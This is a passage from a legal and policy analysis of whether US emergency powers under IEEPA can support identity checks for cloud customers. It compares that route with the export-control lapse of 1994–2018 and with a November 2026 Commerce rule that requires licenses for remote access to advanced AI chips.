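These sums measure different things, from canceled debt to compliance costs, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Commerce's estimate may also be far too low. If each of the 1,837 providers in its high estimate had to spend $1 million to get started, the figure one company gave the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the total would be $1.8 billion. Using the coalition's count of more than 17,000 companies, which is probably too high, the total would be at least $17 billion, about a third of the figure in the evictions case. The rule's cost would reach the range of the Court's smaller cases only under industry's most pessimistic numbers.

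A rule's reach can matter as well as the money involved. In 2022 the Court blocked a workplace vaccine mandate that covered 84 million people, and the emissions case was about whether an agency could move the whole country away from coal. A challenger would therefore describe the cloud rule as identity checks for the internet. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made this argument when it wrote that Commerce cannot require everyone "to get a license to use the Internet". This is an exaggeration if the rule covers only companies and individuals who rent servers, but it becomes more plausible if Commerce extends the rule to proxies and providers end up demanding documents from Americans.

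The novelty of the customer checks would also come up. Roberts found it telling that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in about half a century. Presidents had been imposing tariffs under other laws throughout that time, so their failure to use IEEPA suggested they did not think they could. No president ordered customer checks for cloud companies under IEEPA until 2021, 44 years after its passage. But nobody rented cloud servers in 1977, so the absence of earlier rules is weak evidence of what presidents thought the statute allowed.

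The identity checks probably do not raise a major question, even for the three justices who would consider the issue. Congress plainly gave the president power to regulate foreign transactions, and the challenge to the tariffs was unusually strong because the power to tax belongs to Congress.

### Attacking the emergency itself

A challenger could also argue that there is no longer an emergency, because a threat that officials have described in the same words for 11 years is not unusual. Presidents have renewed this emergency 11 times since 2015, and in the March 2026 renewal notice President Trump again described foreign hacking as an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

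Courts have seldom been willing to hear challenges to whether a declared emergency exists. *Spawr Optical Research* (1982) concerned laser mirrors sold to the Soviet Union and arose under IEEPA's predecessor. A federal appeals court declined to review whether an emergency declared decades earlier still existed, calling such questions essentially political. In the tariff case, the government claimed that emergency declarations are unreviewable. Roberts mentioned the claim, with evident discomfort, as a reason to read the statute narrowly, but he did not say whether it was correct. Hillman points out that the Court never considered whether a trade deficit that has lasted half a century can be unusual.

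The 2024 decision that required judges to interpret statutes for themselves might make emergency declarations slightly easier to challenge. Hillman and the Congressional Research Service both consider it uncertain how much courts will defer to the president's findings under another tariff law, which he turned to after the tariff ruling. The same uncertainty could extend to IEEPA. A judge could decide independently what "unusual and extraordinary" means and still accept the president's account of the facts, in which case the cyber emergency would probably survive. State-backed hacking is foreign, serious and well documented, and it can be extraordinarily severe even if it is common. A challenge would be more likely to succeed against an emergency declared over a slow, familiar problem like the trade deficit.

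As a smaller point, the Blockchain Association noted that no president had given any reason for regulating blockchain networks, although section 1703 requires the president to tell Congress why the steps he takes under IEEPA are necessary. One could say the same of content delivery networks. But an inadequate report does not void a measure under the statute, and a court would probably leave that complaint to Congress.

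### Attacking the way Commerce wrote the rule

Even if IEEPA authorizes the checks, Commerce could lose under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their rules and consider the main objections. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites *Holy Land* to argue that the act applies when an agency carries out IEEPA. Gaps in Commerce's analysis would weaken its defense. It did not estimate how many attacks the checks would prevent, and the president's telecommunications advisory committee had concluded that they were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers. Judges usually let an agency act on a reasonable prediction about national security, but they expect it to address contrary evidence like the committee's.

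Commerce's plan to set the AI thresholds through interpretive rules, without public comment, looks even weaker. An agency can interpret a rule only by explaining what its text already means. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), which the coalition also cites, officials had told a dealer in lions and tigers that a regulation requiring sound enclosures meant an eight-foot fence. The appeals court held that the eight-foot figure required public comment because it could not be derived from the regulation. A threshold of 10^26 operations likewise cannot be derived from a phrase about models that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity".

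Commerce might try to set the thresholds without public comment by claiming an exemption that the coalition did not mention. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a "foreign affairs function" from public comment, and the Treasury regularly uses that exemption for sanctions. Commerce's claim may be weaker because the rule covers what American companies must report to an American agency, and Commerce has already asked the public to comment on the rest of the scheme.

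## Export controls under emergency powers, 1994 to 2018

Even if courts upheld customer checks under IEEPA, emergency powers might be a poor basis for long-term oversight. Export controls are the best test, because presidents ran them under IEEPA for about 23 of the 24 years between August 1994 and August 2018. Licensing went on as before, but the arrangement had weaknesses that only Congress could fully repair. Congress had also designed the controls and expected presidents to keep them in force, an advantage the cloud rule lacks.

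### How an expired law became an emergency

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress had regulated such exports since 1949, always under temporary laws. In 1977 a House committee refused to make the existing law permanent because it wanted to review it periodically. The committee also planned for a lapse, writing in its report that the president could declare an emergency over it and use IEEPA to continue the regulations. The D.C. Circuit quotes the report in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003).

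President Reagan first did this in 1983. The two longest lapses began in 1994 and 2001.

| Period | Legal basis for export controls |
|---|---|
| August 1994 to November 2000 | IEEPA, under an order by President Clinton |
| November 2000 to August 2001 | The 1979 act, after Congress moved its expiry date to August 20, 2001 |
| August 2001 to August 2018 | IEEPA, under an order by President George W. Bush that he and his successors renewed every year |
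| Since August 2018 | Mainly the Export Control Reform Act, which is permanent |

Clinton signed his order on August 19, 1994, the day before the Export Administration Act expired, so export rules continued without a gap. He declared that the expiration posed an unusual and extraordinary threat. Bush did much the same in 2001, and the White House's *Periodic Report on the National Emergency Caused by the Lapse of the Export Administration Act* (2002) attributes the threat to the lapse. Foreign buyers of sensitive American technology could count as the foreign threat that IEEPA requires, but they had already been there when Congress let the act expire.

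Congress tried to replace the act. The Senate Banking Committee approved a bill 20–0 in 1999, but the full Senate never took it up. A revised bill in 2001 had Bush's support, and the Senate passed it 85–14 that September, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). One House committee added 35 amendments to the companion bill, another committee amended it further, and it never became law. Senator Mike Enzi, a sponsor of the Senate bill, counted 12 attempts to change the act since 1994, according to the Congressional Record's *Export Administration Act of 2001*.

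The emergency orders may have made this failure easier to tolerate. Representative Jonathan Bingham said in 1977 that Congress had let the law expire so often partly because emergency powers were available, according to a footnote in the Eleventh Circuit's *Times Publishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2001). One congressman's remark does not prove this, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, five days after the Senate vote, gave Congress other priorities. But 17 more years of emergency renewals are what his explanation would predict. A cloud rule that worked well enough under IEEPA could likewise give Congress less reason to write a law on AI.

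The 2018 act did not end the emergency that Bush declared in 2001, because Congress kept three sections of the 1979 act and directed the president to carry them out through IEEPA. The emergency was still in force in January 2024, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Casey, Rennack and Elsea 2024).

### What kept working

Commerce kept issuing licenses and prosecutors kept bringing cases. In 1987 an appeals court upheld a conviction for trying to break the export rules in April 1985, when only an emergency order kept them in force. In 2005 a trial court wrote that judges had "uniformly" treated the 1979 act as fully effective during its lapses.

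Presidents ran into trouble when they needed something that IEEPA did not provide. In 2005, a judge held that the ban on conspiring to break the export rules had lapsed with the Export Administration Act, because IEEPA had no conspiracy offense and the president could not create one by order. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear a company's direct appeal against export sanctions. The regulations provided for such appeals, but only Congress can give the court jurisdiction, so the company had to start in a lower court.

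An AI oversight program under IEEPA would have the same limits. Commerce could use the statute's powers and penalties, but it could not create a new crime or a specialist court for disputes over model testing.

The rulings also support the cloud rule less than they appear to. Judges accepted the emergency orders largely because Congress had written the export controls, renewed them repeatedly and expected presidents to keep them in force when the statute lapsed. IEEPA also explicitly mentions exports. Congress has never passed a law on customer checks for cloud companies, so a president who orders them under IEEPA is starting a new program.

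### Weaker penalties and borrowed badges

The Senate Banking Committee's *The Export Administration Act of 2001* (2001) called IEEPA "a poor instrument for maintaining export controls indefinitely", partly because IEEPA's penalties were lower than those in the expired act. The committee thought both were far too low to deter violations. Congress increased IEEPA's penalties in 2006 and again in 2007, when it also added a conspiracy offense, which IEEPA had lacked. The cloud rule would benefit from those increases, which came more than a decade after the 1994 lapse.

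When the 1979 act lapsed, Commerce's enforcement agents lost their authority to make arrests, carry guns and execute search warrants. To do their jobs, they had to become special deputy US marshals, which took time and money. The lapse was also awkward abroad, because American officials were urging former Soviet countries to strengthen their export control laws when the United States had let its own expire.

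Identity checks may not need armed agents, since providers would do most of the checking. Oversight of AI developers could be more demanding if inspectors had to enter a data center or search for evidence that a company had hidden a dangerous model. Congress would have to give inspectors that authority.

### The fight over license data

Exporters' license applications can reveal who their customers are and what they plan to sell. Section 12(c) of the 1979 act kept this information confidential. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, and its Exemption 3 protects only material that another *statute* specifically exempts. Once the 1979 act had expired, journalists and campaigners could argue that no such statute protected the applications.

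Two Florida newspapers asked for the names of companies licensed to export to Cuba between 1996 and 1999, along with the goods and services involved. A trial judge ordered the Commerce Department to release the records, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed in January 2001. The court thought it "truly nonsensical" to protect applications from before August 1994 and after November 2000 but release those in between.

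The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, sought details of license applications for exports to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, but lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit in 2003. The majority acknowledged that the group's argument was simple but called it too formalistic. It reasoned that Congress had protected this information for half a century, knew that presidents kept the rules in force when the act lapsed, and had extended the act in 2000 partly to keep the data secret.

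Judge Raymond Randolph wrote in dissent that the majority had continued to apply Congress's intent after the law containing it had expired, and compared this to the Cheshire Cat's grin, which remains after the cat has gone. He pointed out that IEEPA does not mention the export act, and that the 1977 committee report discusses continuing the regulations but not the confidentiality provision.

Randolph's reading is closer to the text, because Exemption 3 requires a statute, and an executive order is not one. The majority's result made more practical sense, because exporters had submitted the information on a promise of secrecy. But the Supreme Court's close reading of IEEPA in the tariff case suggests that judges today would be more receptive to an argument like Randolph's.

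A California judge took a similar view in 2013, in a case brought by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Frontier Found. v. Dep't of Commerce* (2013), the judge held that the confidentiality provision had expired, that IEEPA did not qualify under Exemption 3, and that an executive order was not a statute. Commerce therefore could not use the exemption to withhold the records.

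Congress then passed a law on section 12(c). Koppel (2015), a Justice Department lawyer, told the appeals court in January 2015 that President Obama had signed it three weeks earlier. Blutstein (2015) wrote in *Court opinion issued Nov. 6, 2015* that the law appeared to revive the expired act retroactively. The Ninth Circuit (2015) set aside the 2013 ruling that November and sent the case back to the trial court.

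Congress had to pass two acts, in 2000 and 2014, to protect data that the government had promised to keep secret. Training reports could cause the same dispute, because they would contain details of foreign developers' chips and security, and IEEPA has no general confidentiality provision for them. Commerce could try to use a different exemption, for confidential business information, but it would have to show that the particular records qualified. The lack of a confidentiality provision would matter more for American developers, whose safety tests might describe exactly how to make a model do something dangerous.

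### How long emergencies last

The House committee that drafted IEEPA wrote in 1977 that emergencies are "by their nature rare and brief". As of September 1, 2025, presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to an update by Casey and colleagues. In January 2024, the totals were 69 declared and 39 in force. Presidents thus declared eight emergencies in under 20 months, or about five a year, compared with an average of about 1.5 a year since 1990.

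The Iran emergency, which President Carter declared on November 14, 1979, is the oldest national emergency still in effect, at 47 years. Casey and colleagues explain that it continues largely to provide a legal basis for settling who owns the former shah's disputed assets.

IEEPA emergencies have lasted more than nine years on average. Those declared in the 1980s averaged four years, those from the 1990s averaged 11, and those from the 2000s averaged 15. These figures understate how long the emergencies will last, because many have not ended. The 2015 cyber emergency has lasted 11 years, which is not unusual.

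Other national emergencies are much shorter, and six of the nine that did not use IEEPA ended within three years. IEEPA emergencies probably last longer because presidents use them for sanctions, and ending an emergency could release frozen assets. A cloud rule would create a similar incentive to prolong an emergency. Once providers had built identity systems and investigators relied on the records, a president would have to keep declaring an emergency or give up the checks.

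As of September 2025, Congress had never ended an IEEPA emergency. The COVID-19 emergency rested on other laws.

### The argument for using emergency powers

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele argues that laws like IEEPA bring emergencies inside the constitutional order, because Congress debates the powers in advance. Casey and colleagues report that some scholars see IEEPA as a useful way for presidents to carry out Congress's wishes quickly.

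Export controls support that view, since Clinton could preserve a whole regulatory system with one signature, but the cloud rule does not. President Trump also needed only one signature, in January 2021, yet nearly six years later providers still have no duty to check their customers. Emergency powers let a president skip the legislative debate, but an agency still has to work out who must do what, and the cloud rule stalled at that stage. Emergency powers would save the most time if Commerce already had a finished AI rule that needed only a legal basis.

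IEEPA also provides penalties and a way to reach foreign actors through the Americans who deal with them. A president can order a cloud company in Virginia to refuse a customer in Minsk without Belarus's help. Since 2001, some IEEPA orders have allowed officials to freeze the property of Americans involved in a foreign threat. That makes the statute well suited to acting against, for example, an AI company that knowingly helps a foreign military, but not to routine supervision of companies that have done nothing wrong.

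Perhaps the best argument for using IEEPA is that Congress often fails to act even when most of its members agree. If presidents had waited for the 2001 export bill, the United States might have gone 17 years without general controls on dual-use exports. An AI emergency could develop within months, and a flawed order might then be better than no rule. This argument is good for a sudden foreign threat, but much less persuasive for identity checks that Commerce has been considering since 2021, because Congress has had plenty of time to debate them.

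Congress can also let presidents use IEEPA's tools without an emergency. In 1986 it told President Reagan to use the statute to help Haiti recover assets that its former dictator, Jean-Claude Duvalier, had allegedly stolen, and waived the requirement to declare an emergency. Casey and colleagues list many later sanctions laws that authorize the use of IEEPA's powers. A short law could do the same for cloud customer checks. That would keep the existing penalties and remove the need to renew the emergency each year. But unless Congress changed the wording, the powers would still cover only property in which a foreigner has an interest.

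### The argument against permanent emergencies

The House committee behind IEEPA thought a state of emergency should not be normal. Several legal scholars believe it has become normal. Sanford Levinson and Bruce Ackerman argue that government by emergency undermines the rule of law. Jules Lobel and Jason Luong are among those who say IEEPA still has problems it was supposed to fix, such as the lack of effective time limits and real review by Congress.

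This objection applies especially well to AI oversight because the need for oversight is predictable. Companies will probably be training powerful models for decades, and officials can plan for that. An emergency declaration might make sense when a particular model or attack creates a sudden danger, but it is a strange way to authorize annual reports. If every long-term technology risk counts as an emergency, the term no longer limits what a president can do.

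The most serious problem with applying IEEPA to AI is the statute's focus on foreign threats. When Congress wrote it, a Senate report said it would not authorize the president to regulate purely domestic transactions or to seize records. Critics worry that the limit on regulating domestic transactions has become too weak. A 1983 *Harvard Law Review* article called it "a limitation without substance", and Casey and colleagues note that few major transactions today involve no foreign interest at all.

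A president might use that reasoning to reach American AI developers, most of which probably have some foreign investors, suppliers or customers. But besides a foreign property interest, IEEPA requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad. If a California company lost control of its own model, the threat would be domestic. An order could cover the company's sales to foreigners but leave out the model it used only in its own offices. That would be a bad way to choose which models to inspect, particularly since the largest known models are American.

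Emergency rules can also end quickly. A new president revoked the AI sections of the 2023 order after less than 15 months. An emergency can also lapse by mistake. In June 2012, the government failed to publish a notice in time to renew an emergency that protected Russian assets connected with nuclear disarmament, and President Obama had to declare a new emergency four days later. Under a cloud rule, the same mistake could leave providers with no duty to check customers until the president signed a new order.

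Although emergency powers must be renewed every year, Clinton, Bush, Obama and Trump all kept export controls going because both parties wanted them. An oversight program that ran for 30 years on the same basis would need 30 renewals, probably from at least four presidents, and AI policy has not had that kind of agreement so far. A statute would not guarantee enforcement either, since a president can appoint officials who do very little. But repealing a statute would require a new law, whereas a president can revoke an order immediately.

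The remaining objection to using IEEPA is that Congress does not design the program. The 2001 export bill would have set rules for how Commerce judged risks, let companies ask for items to be removed from the control list, and funded training for licensing officers. The Senate Banking Committee added a provision ending the president's authority on September 30, 2004, unless he reported on how the system was working and either proposed reforms or certified that none were needed. IEEPA contains no comparable instructions for an AI program.

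Funding is a smaller problem for identity checks than for testing advanced models. Providers would bear most of the cost of identity checks, but the government would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power to test models. A president can order an agency to do the testing, but Congress decides whether to fund it. The agency might also struggle to hire good people if its program could end at the next inauguration.

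### Making emergencies expire

Under the most common reform proposal, an emergency would end unless Congress approved it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed a 30-day limit in the National Security Powers Act of 2021. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced a similar approval requirement in the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2023. Under these bills, Congress would no longer have to overcome a veto to end an emergency, because the emergency would lapse unless a majority in both chambers voted to continue it.

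The effect on the cloud rule would depend on what Congress had to approve. Congress would probably have approved the 2015 cyber emergency, since it had authorized sanctions for cyber espionage only a few months earlier. But if lawmakers voted only on the emergency, a later president could still use it for something they had never considered, as Biden did with AI training reports. A better version would require a separate vote on any major new use.

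The history of export controls shows the risk of requiring Congress to approve emergencies. Congress failed for years to renew a law that had broad support, and it might also have failed to approve the emergency, which would have ended the controls. But the prospect of losing them might have forced Congress to act much sooner. It fixed the confidentiality rules, which suggests that it can act when the harm from inaction is clear. An approval requirement would probably be good for emergency law in general, but it would make IEEPA an even less reliable basis for AI oversight, because a single missed vote could end the program.

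Casey and colleagues also discuss more modest changes. Congress could define "national emergency" and "unusual and extraordinary threat", or require a court to find certain facts before or soon after a president uses the powers. A 1792 law similarly required a judge to confirm that an insurrection was too strong for ordinary law enforcement before the president could call out the militia. For AI, a court could check whether there was real evidence of a foreign threat, although judges would have trouble assessing classified claims about a model's abilities.

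Congress could also create permanent powers to keep assets frozen after an emergency ends, which would remove one reason for endless renewals. A similar law for cloud companies could let the president start customer checks in a genuine emergency and give Congress a fixed period, perhaps a year, to decide whether to make them permanent. Providers would know from the start that the emergency rules were temporary, and the president could still act quickly against a new foreign threat. American developers would need a separate law, because even a well-designed emergency statute is poorly suited to supervising ordinary domestic business.

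## The November 2026 remote access rule and other routes without emergency powers

In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted one kind of cloud computing under the Export Control Reform Act, a permanent 2018 statute that does not depend on an emergency. Its new rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to foreign data centers that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Data center operators must now check who their larger customers are and who owns them, but the rule leaves out most of the people the 2021 order was meant to cover.

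### Buying chips and renting them

American export rules already restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries in other countries. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A Shenzhen company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy these chips without a license, but it could rent them from a nearby data center.

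In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The regulations control the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer in Shenzhen rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only the results of its calculations are sent to the customer. The bureau similarly allowed foreigners to use software on American servers remotely, as long as they could not download it and did not receive code, a license key or controlled technology.

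In its second large chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China might use infrastructure as a service to undermine the controls and that the bureau was still considering a response. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025), took this as an admission that the chip rules did not cover cloud services. If so, ITIF's 2021 suggestion that Commerce could use export controls instead of customer checks was less simple than it sounded.

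The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been slow to restrict Megaspeed's supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is an unusual disclosure for an agency to make about its own regulation.

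### When a supplier needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order on terminology. Under the new section, a supplier needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will give a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba, but China is plainly the main concern.

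The supplier may be an American manufacturer or a foreign company passing the chips on. The control also covers chips built into larger foreign-made equipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that suppliers cannot use the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content. American jurisdiction depends on the chip, so the control applies whether or not the data center has an American owner.

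A data center may also buy its chips for an innocent purpose and take on a Chinese customer a year later, in which case the operator must get a license itself. Export regulations define an "in-country transfer" as a change in the end user *or the end use* of an item within a foreign country, so a new use can count as a transfer even if nobody moves the machine. This lets the bureau restrict the rental without declaring it an export. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarized the rule as treating remote access as an export, but Wiley's description is more accurate, because the bureau has narrowed its 2009 position a good deal without abandoning it.

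The bureau will decide license applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. A data center operator may have trouble applying this exemption because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and the operator ordinarily cannot see which one a customer is running.

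The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because the bureau thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. Buyers with an American parent are excluded from that requirement if the supplier files certain reports. The exclusion does not apply to section 744.24, so an American company still has to know whether its data center in Malaysia is serving Chinese companies.

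### How many chips make a significant volume

The threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. The bureau's 2023 chip rule introduced this measure, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

The speed is the theoretical maximum, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits it is half as fast, but each operation has twice as many bits, so the result is the same. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to get under a limit by quoting a slower speed at a higher precision. TPP also excludes the gain from skipping zeros, a common shortcut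 that can double the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet.

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips that would pass the threshold:

| Chip | Peak speed used | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | About 2,615 trillion at 8 bits | About 20,900 | About 574 |
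| Nvidia B200 | About 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | About 36,000 | About 334 |

The threshold is far lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order. That order's interim test involved a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at 16 bits is a TPP of 1.6 billion, 133 times as high. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year. They would need more than two years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and more than ten to reach 10^26 operations. A customer with that many chips could still fine-tune a large model, train a smaller one or run a finished model for many users. The bureau wrote that it wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

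Whether an operator needs a license can depend on whose use counts toward the total. Morrison Foerster describes computing power provided to "companies" with the relevant headquarters, while the bureau's preamble and Wiley refer to "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, an operator that has to add their use together reaches 1,000 chips and needs a license. It would not need one if it counted each customer separately, because each is well below the threshold. A final rule should settle this in its definitions.

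### Linked data centers

Operators could easily avoid a per-building limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, so the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". These are facilities on a shared network that pool resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has 800 in total, which puts it over the threshold. If the sites were not linked, each would count separately, with a TPP of about 6.3 million, and the customer would stay below the threshold.

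Large cloud companies usually connect their sites this way, so the definition could cover much of their network. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Small independent operators are less likely to exceed the threshold, so a Chinese company could get around the rule by renting 500 H100s from each of four unrelated businesses, none of which would exceed it.

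Training is hard to split this way because the chips must constantly exchange updates, but running a finished model is much easier to split, since each site can answer different users' requests on its own. That may be why SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### Finding out who the customer is

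To apply these tests, a data center operator has to know where a customer's headquarters are, who its ultimate parent is, and how much capacity the customer uses across linked sites. The bureau therefore requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. The section also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells to a Singapore reseller has to ask about the reseller's customers too.

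For example, an operator in Malaysia might own 2,000 H100s and rent 700 of them to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The customer's TPP is about 11.1 million, so its contract does not need a license. If the customer asks for another 100 chips in March 2027, its total rises to about 12.7 million, and the operator must get a license before providing them. An operator that had recorded only the customer's Singapore address would have missed this requirement. When the operator next orders chips from an American supplier, the supplier will also want to know about the contract, because whether the supplier needs a license depends on what it knows about how the data center will use the chips.

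Operators that already served such customers above the threshold on November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise, under section 744.24(b)(3), they "face future export restrictions". This wording is odd, because a regulation normally forbids something and then penalizes it. The bureau may have chosen a threat because continuing an existing service does not change how anyone uses the chips, so it may not count as a transfer. The threat could be enough anyway, since a data center that cannot buy new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years.

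Commerce had tried customer checks as a license condition earlier in the year. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China if, among other things, the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the other conditions include testing by an American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China at half of American sales. The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, including the H200 and the MI325X. A Chinese company can therefore apply to have H200s shipped to it in China, and under the November rule a foreign provider can apply to rent H200s to that company.

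### What a permanent statute provides

Under the Export Control Reform Act, Commerce can control exports, reexports and in-country transfers without a declared emergency, yearly renewals or a foreign interest in property. The act also has provisions on confidentiality and enforcement agents' powers that IEEPA lacks. The authority line for this part of the export regulations has usually cited IEEPA as well, mainly for older controls, but a licensing rule for chips doesn't need it.

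The act also let Commerce move fast. Commerce issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce cited the 2018 act as its authority to skip the usual notice and comment. The bureau filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The 2021 order still has no final rule. Political pressure over Megaspeed accounts for much of the difference, but the comparison badly weakens the argument that a president needs IEEPA to act quickly on AI.

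This faster route also leaves companies fewer grounds to challenge a rule, because Congress exempted export control functions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A data center operator challenging section 744.24 could not use most of the procedural arguments available against the cloud rule, and would probably have to argue that the bureau had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute. Because Congress authorized controls on items, the operator could claim that the bureau exceeded the statute by regulating a service and calling it a transfer. The bureau's two advisory opinions would help the operator, although they concerned whether cloud computing was itself subject to the regulations, not what someone may do with a chip that is subject to them.

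Commerce also cannot use the export statute to control items that IEEPA's exceptions for information protect. But the argument that defeated the TikTok bans would be difficult to make against the new rule, because a chip is not a film or a news feed and the rule does not single out any app or publisher.

A rule issued under a permanent statute can also be rescinded. The November rule largely rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the bureau never enforced. Another president could rescind section 744.24 in the same way, though the statute would still authorize a replacement.

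### The two rules compared

The 2024 proposal and the November rule both make computing companies investigate their customers, but they have little else in common.

| | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | IEEPA and the 2015 cyber emergency | Export Control Reform Act |
| Who has to act | American cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and operators of foreign data centers |
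| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau |
| Where the chips are | In the United States or abroad, if an American provider rents them out | Outside the United States |
| Minimum size | None for identity checks | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Main purpose | Tracing hackers, and learning about large training runs | Limiting Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips |
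| What the government receives | Yearly certifications and training reports | License applications |
| Whether the customer needs permission | No | Yes |

The November rule would not have helped against the GRU's 2016 operation, which needed a few ordinary servers rather than 758 AI chips. Section 744.24 does not require American web hosts to ask who their customers are. The rule would also not help against a ransomware gang renting a small server in Amsterdam, wherever its members live.

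The rule also omits most foreign AI developers. A French or Saudi company could train a model of any size on rented chips without anyone reporting it under section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers to report the largest of those training runs to Commerce. But it would have let a Chinese developer go ahead after its provider filed a report, whereas the November rule lets the bureau refuse.

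Section 744.24 has an odd gap inside the United States. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents a thousand H100s in Virginia, because nobody exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The bureau's summary refers throughout to overseas data centers. The abandoned training reports would have covered such a customer if its model was large enough, and the identity checks would have covered it whatever the model's size. Chinese developers may still avoid training their best models where American investigators can get a warrant for the servers.

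The rule's narrowness does make it easier to justify. Few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips, so operators can properly investigate each one, including its ownership. A company that buys that much computing power also tends to leave more traces than a person with a stolen credit card. The measure is also directly connected to its purpose, since the bureau wants to deny Chinese companies computing power and the license requirement does that.

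### Objections from industry

Comments on the rule are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be among the main subjects. The firm also says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely were lawful. Operators who relied on the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to be annoyed if the bureau now treats their contracts as suspect.

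By December 4, about two weeks after the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. Some of this business will presumably resume when companies get licenses, so the figure does not measure permanent losses. It also combines at least two causes, because the new license requirement for Southeast Asia affects data centers with no Chinese customers.

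Sheppard Mullin warned in 2025 that, in the longer term, cloud companies in Southeast Asia might choose chips from China's Huawei if American ones came with too many restrictions, because they want to serve China, the region's largest customer. At the time, companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India were lobbying against the previous rule. American cloud providers gave Commerce a similar warning about lost customers in 2024. The risk is more serious for AI chips in one respect, because the lost sale would help a Chinese chipmaker the United States is trying to hold back. But that risk depends on Huawei having enough good chips to sell abroad, and the customers the rule targets want American chips because they are better.

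SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China itself. If so, smuggling is a large problem that customer checks at foreign data centers cannot solve, although the license requirements for the five countries are meant to address it.

### Bills in Congress

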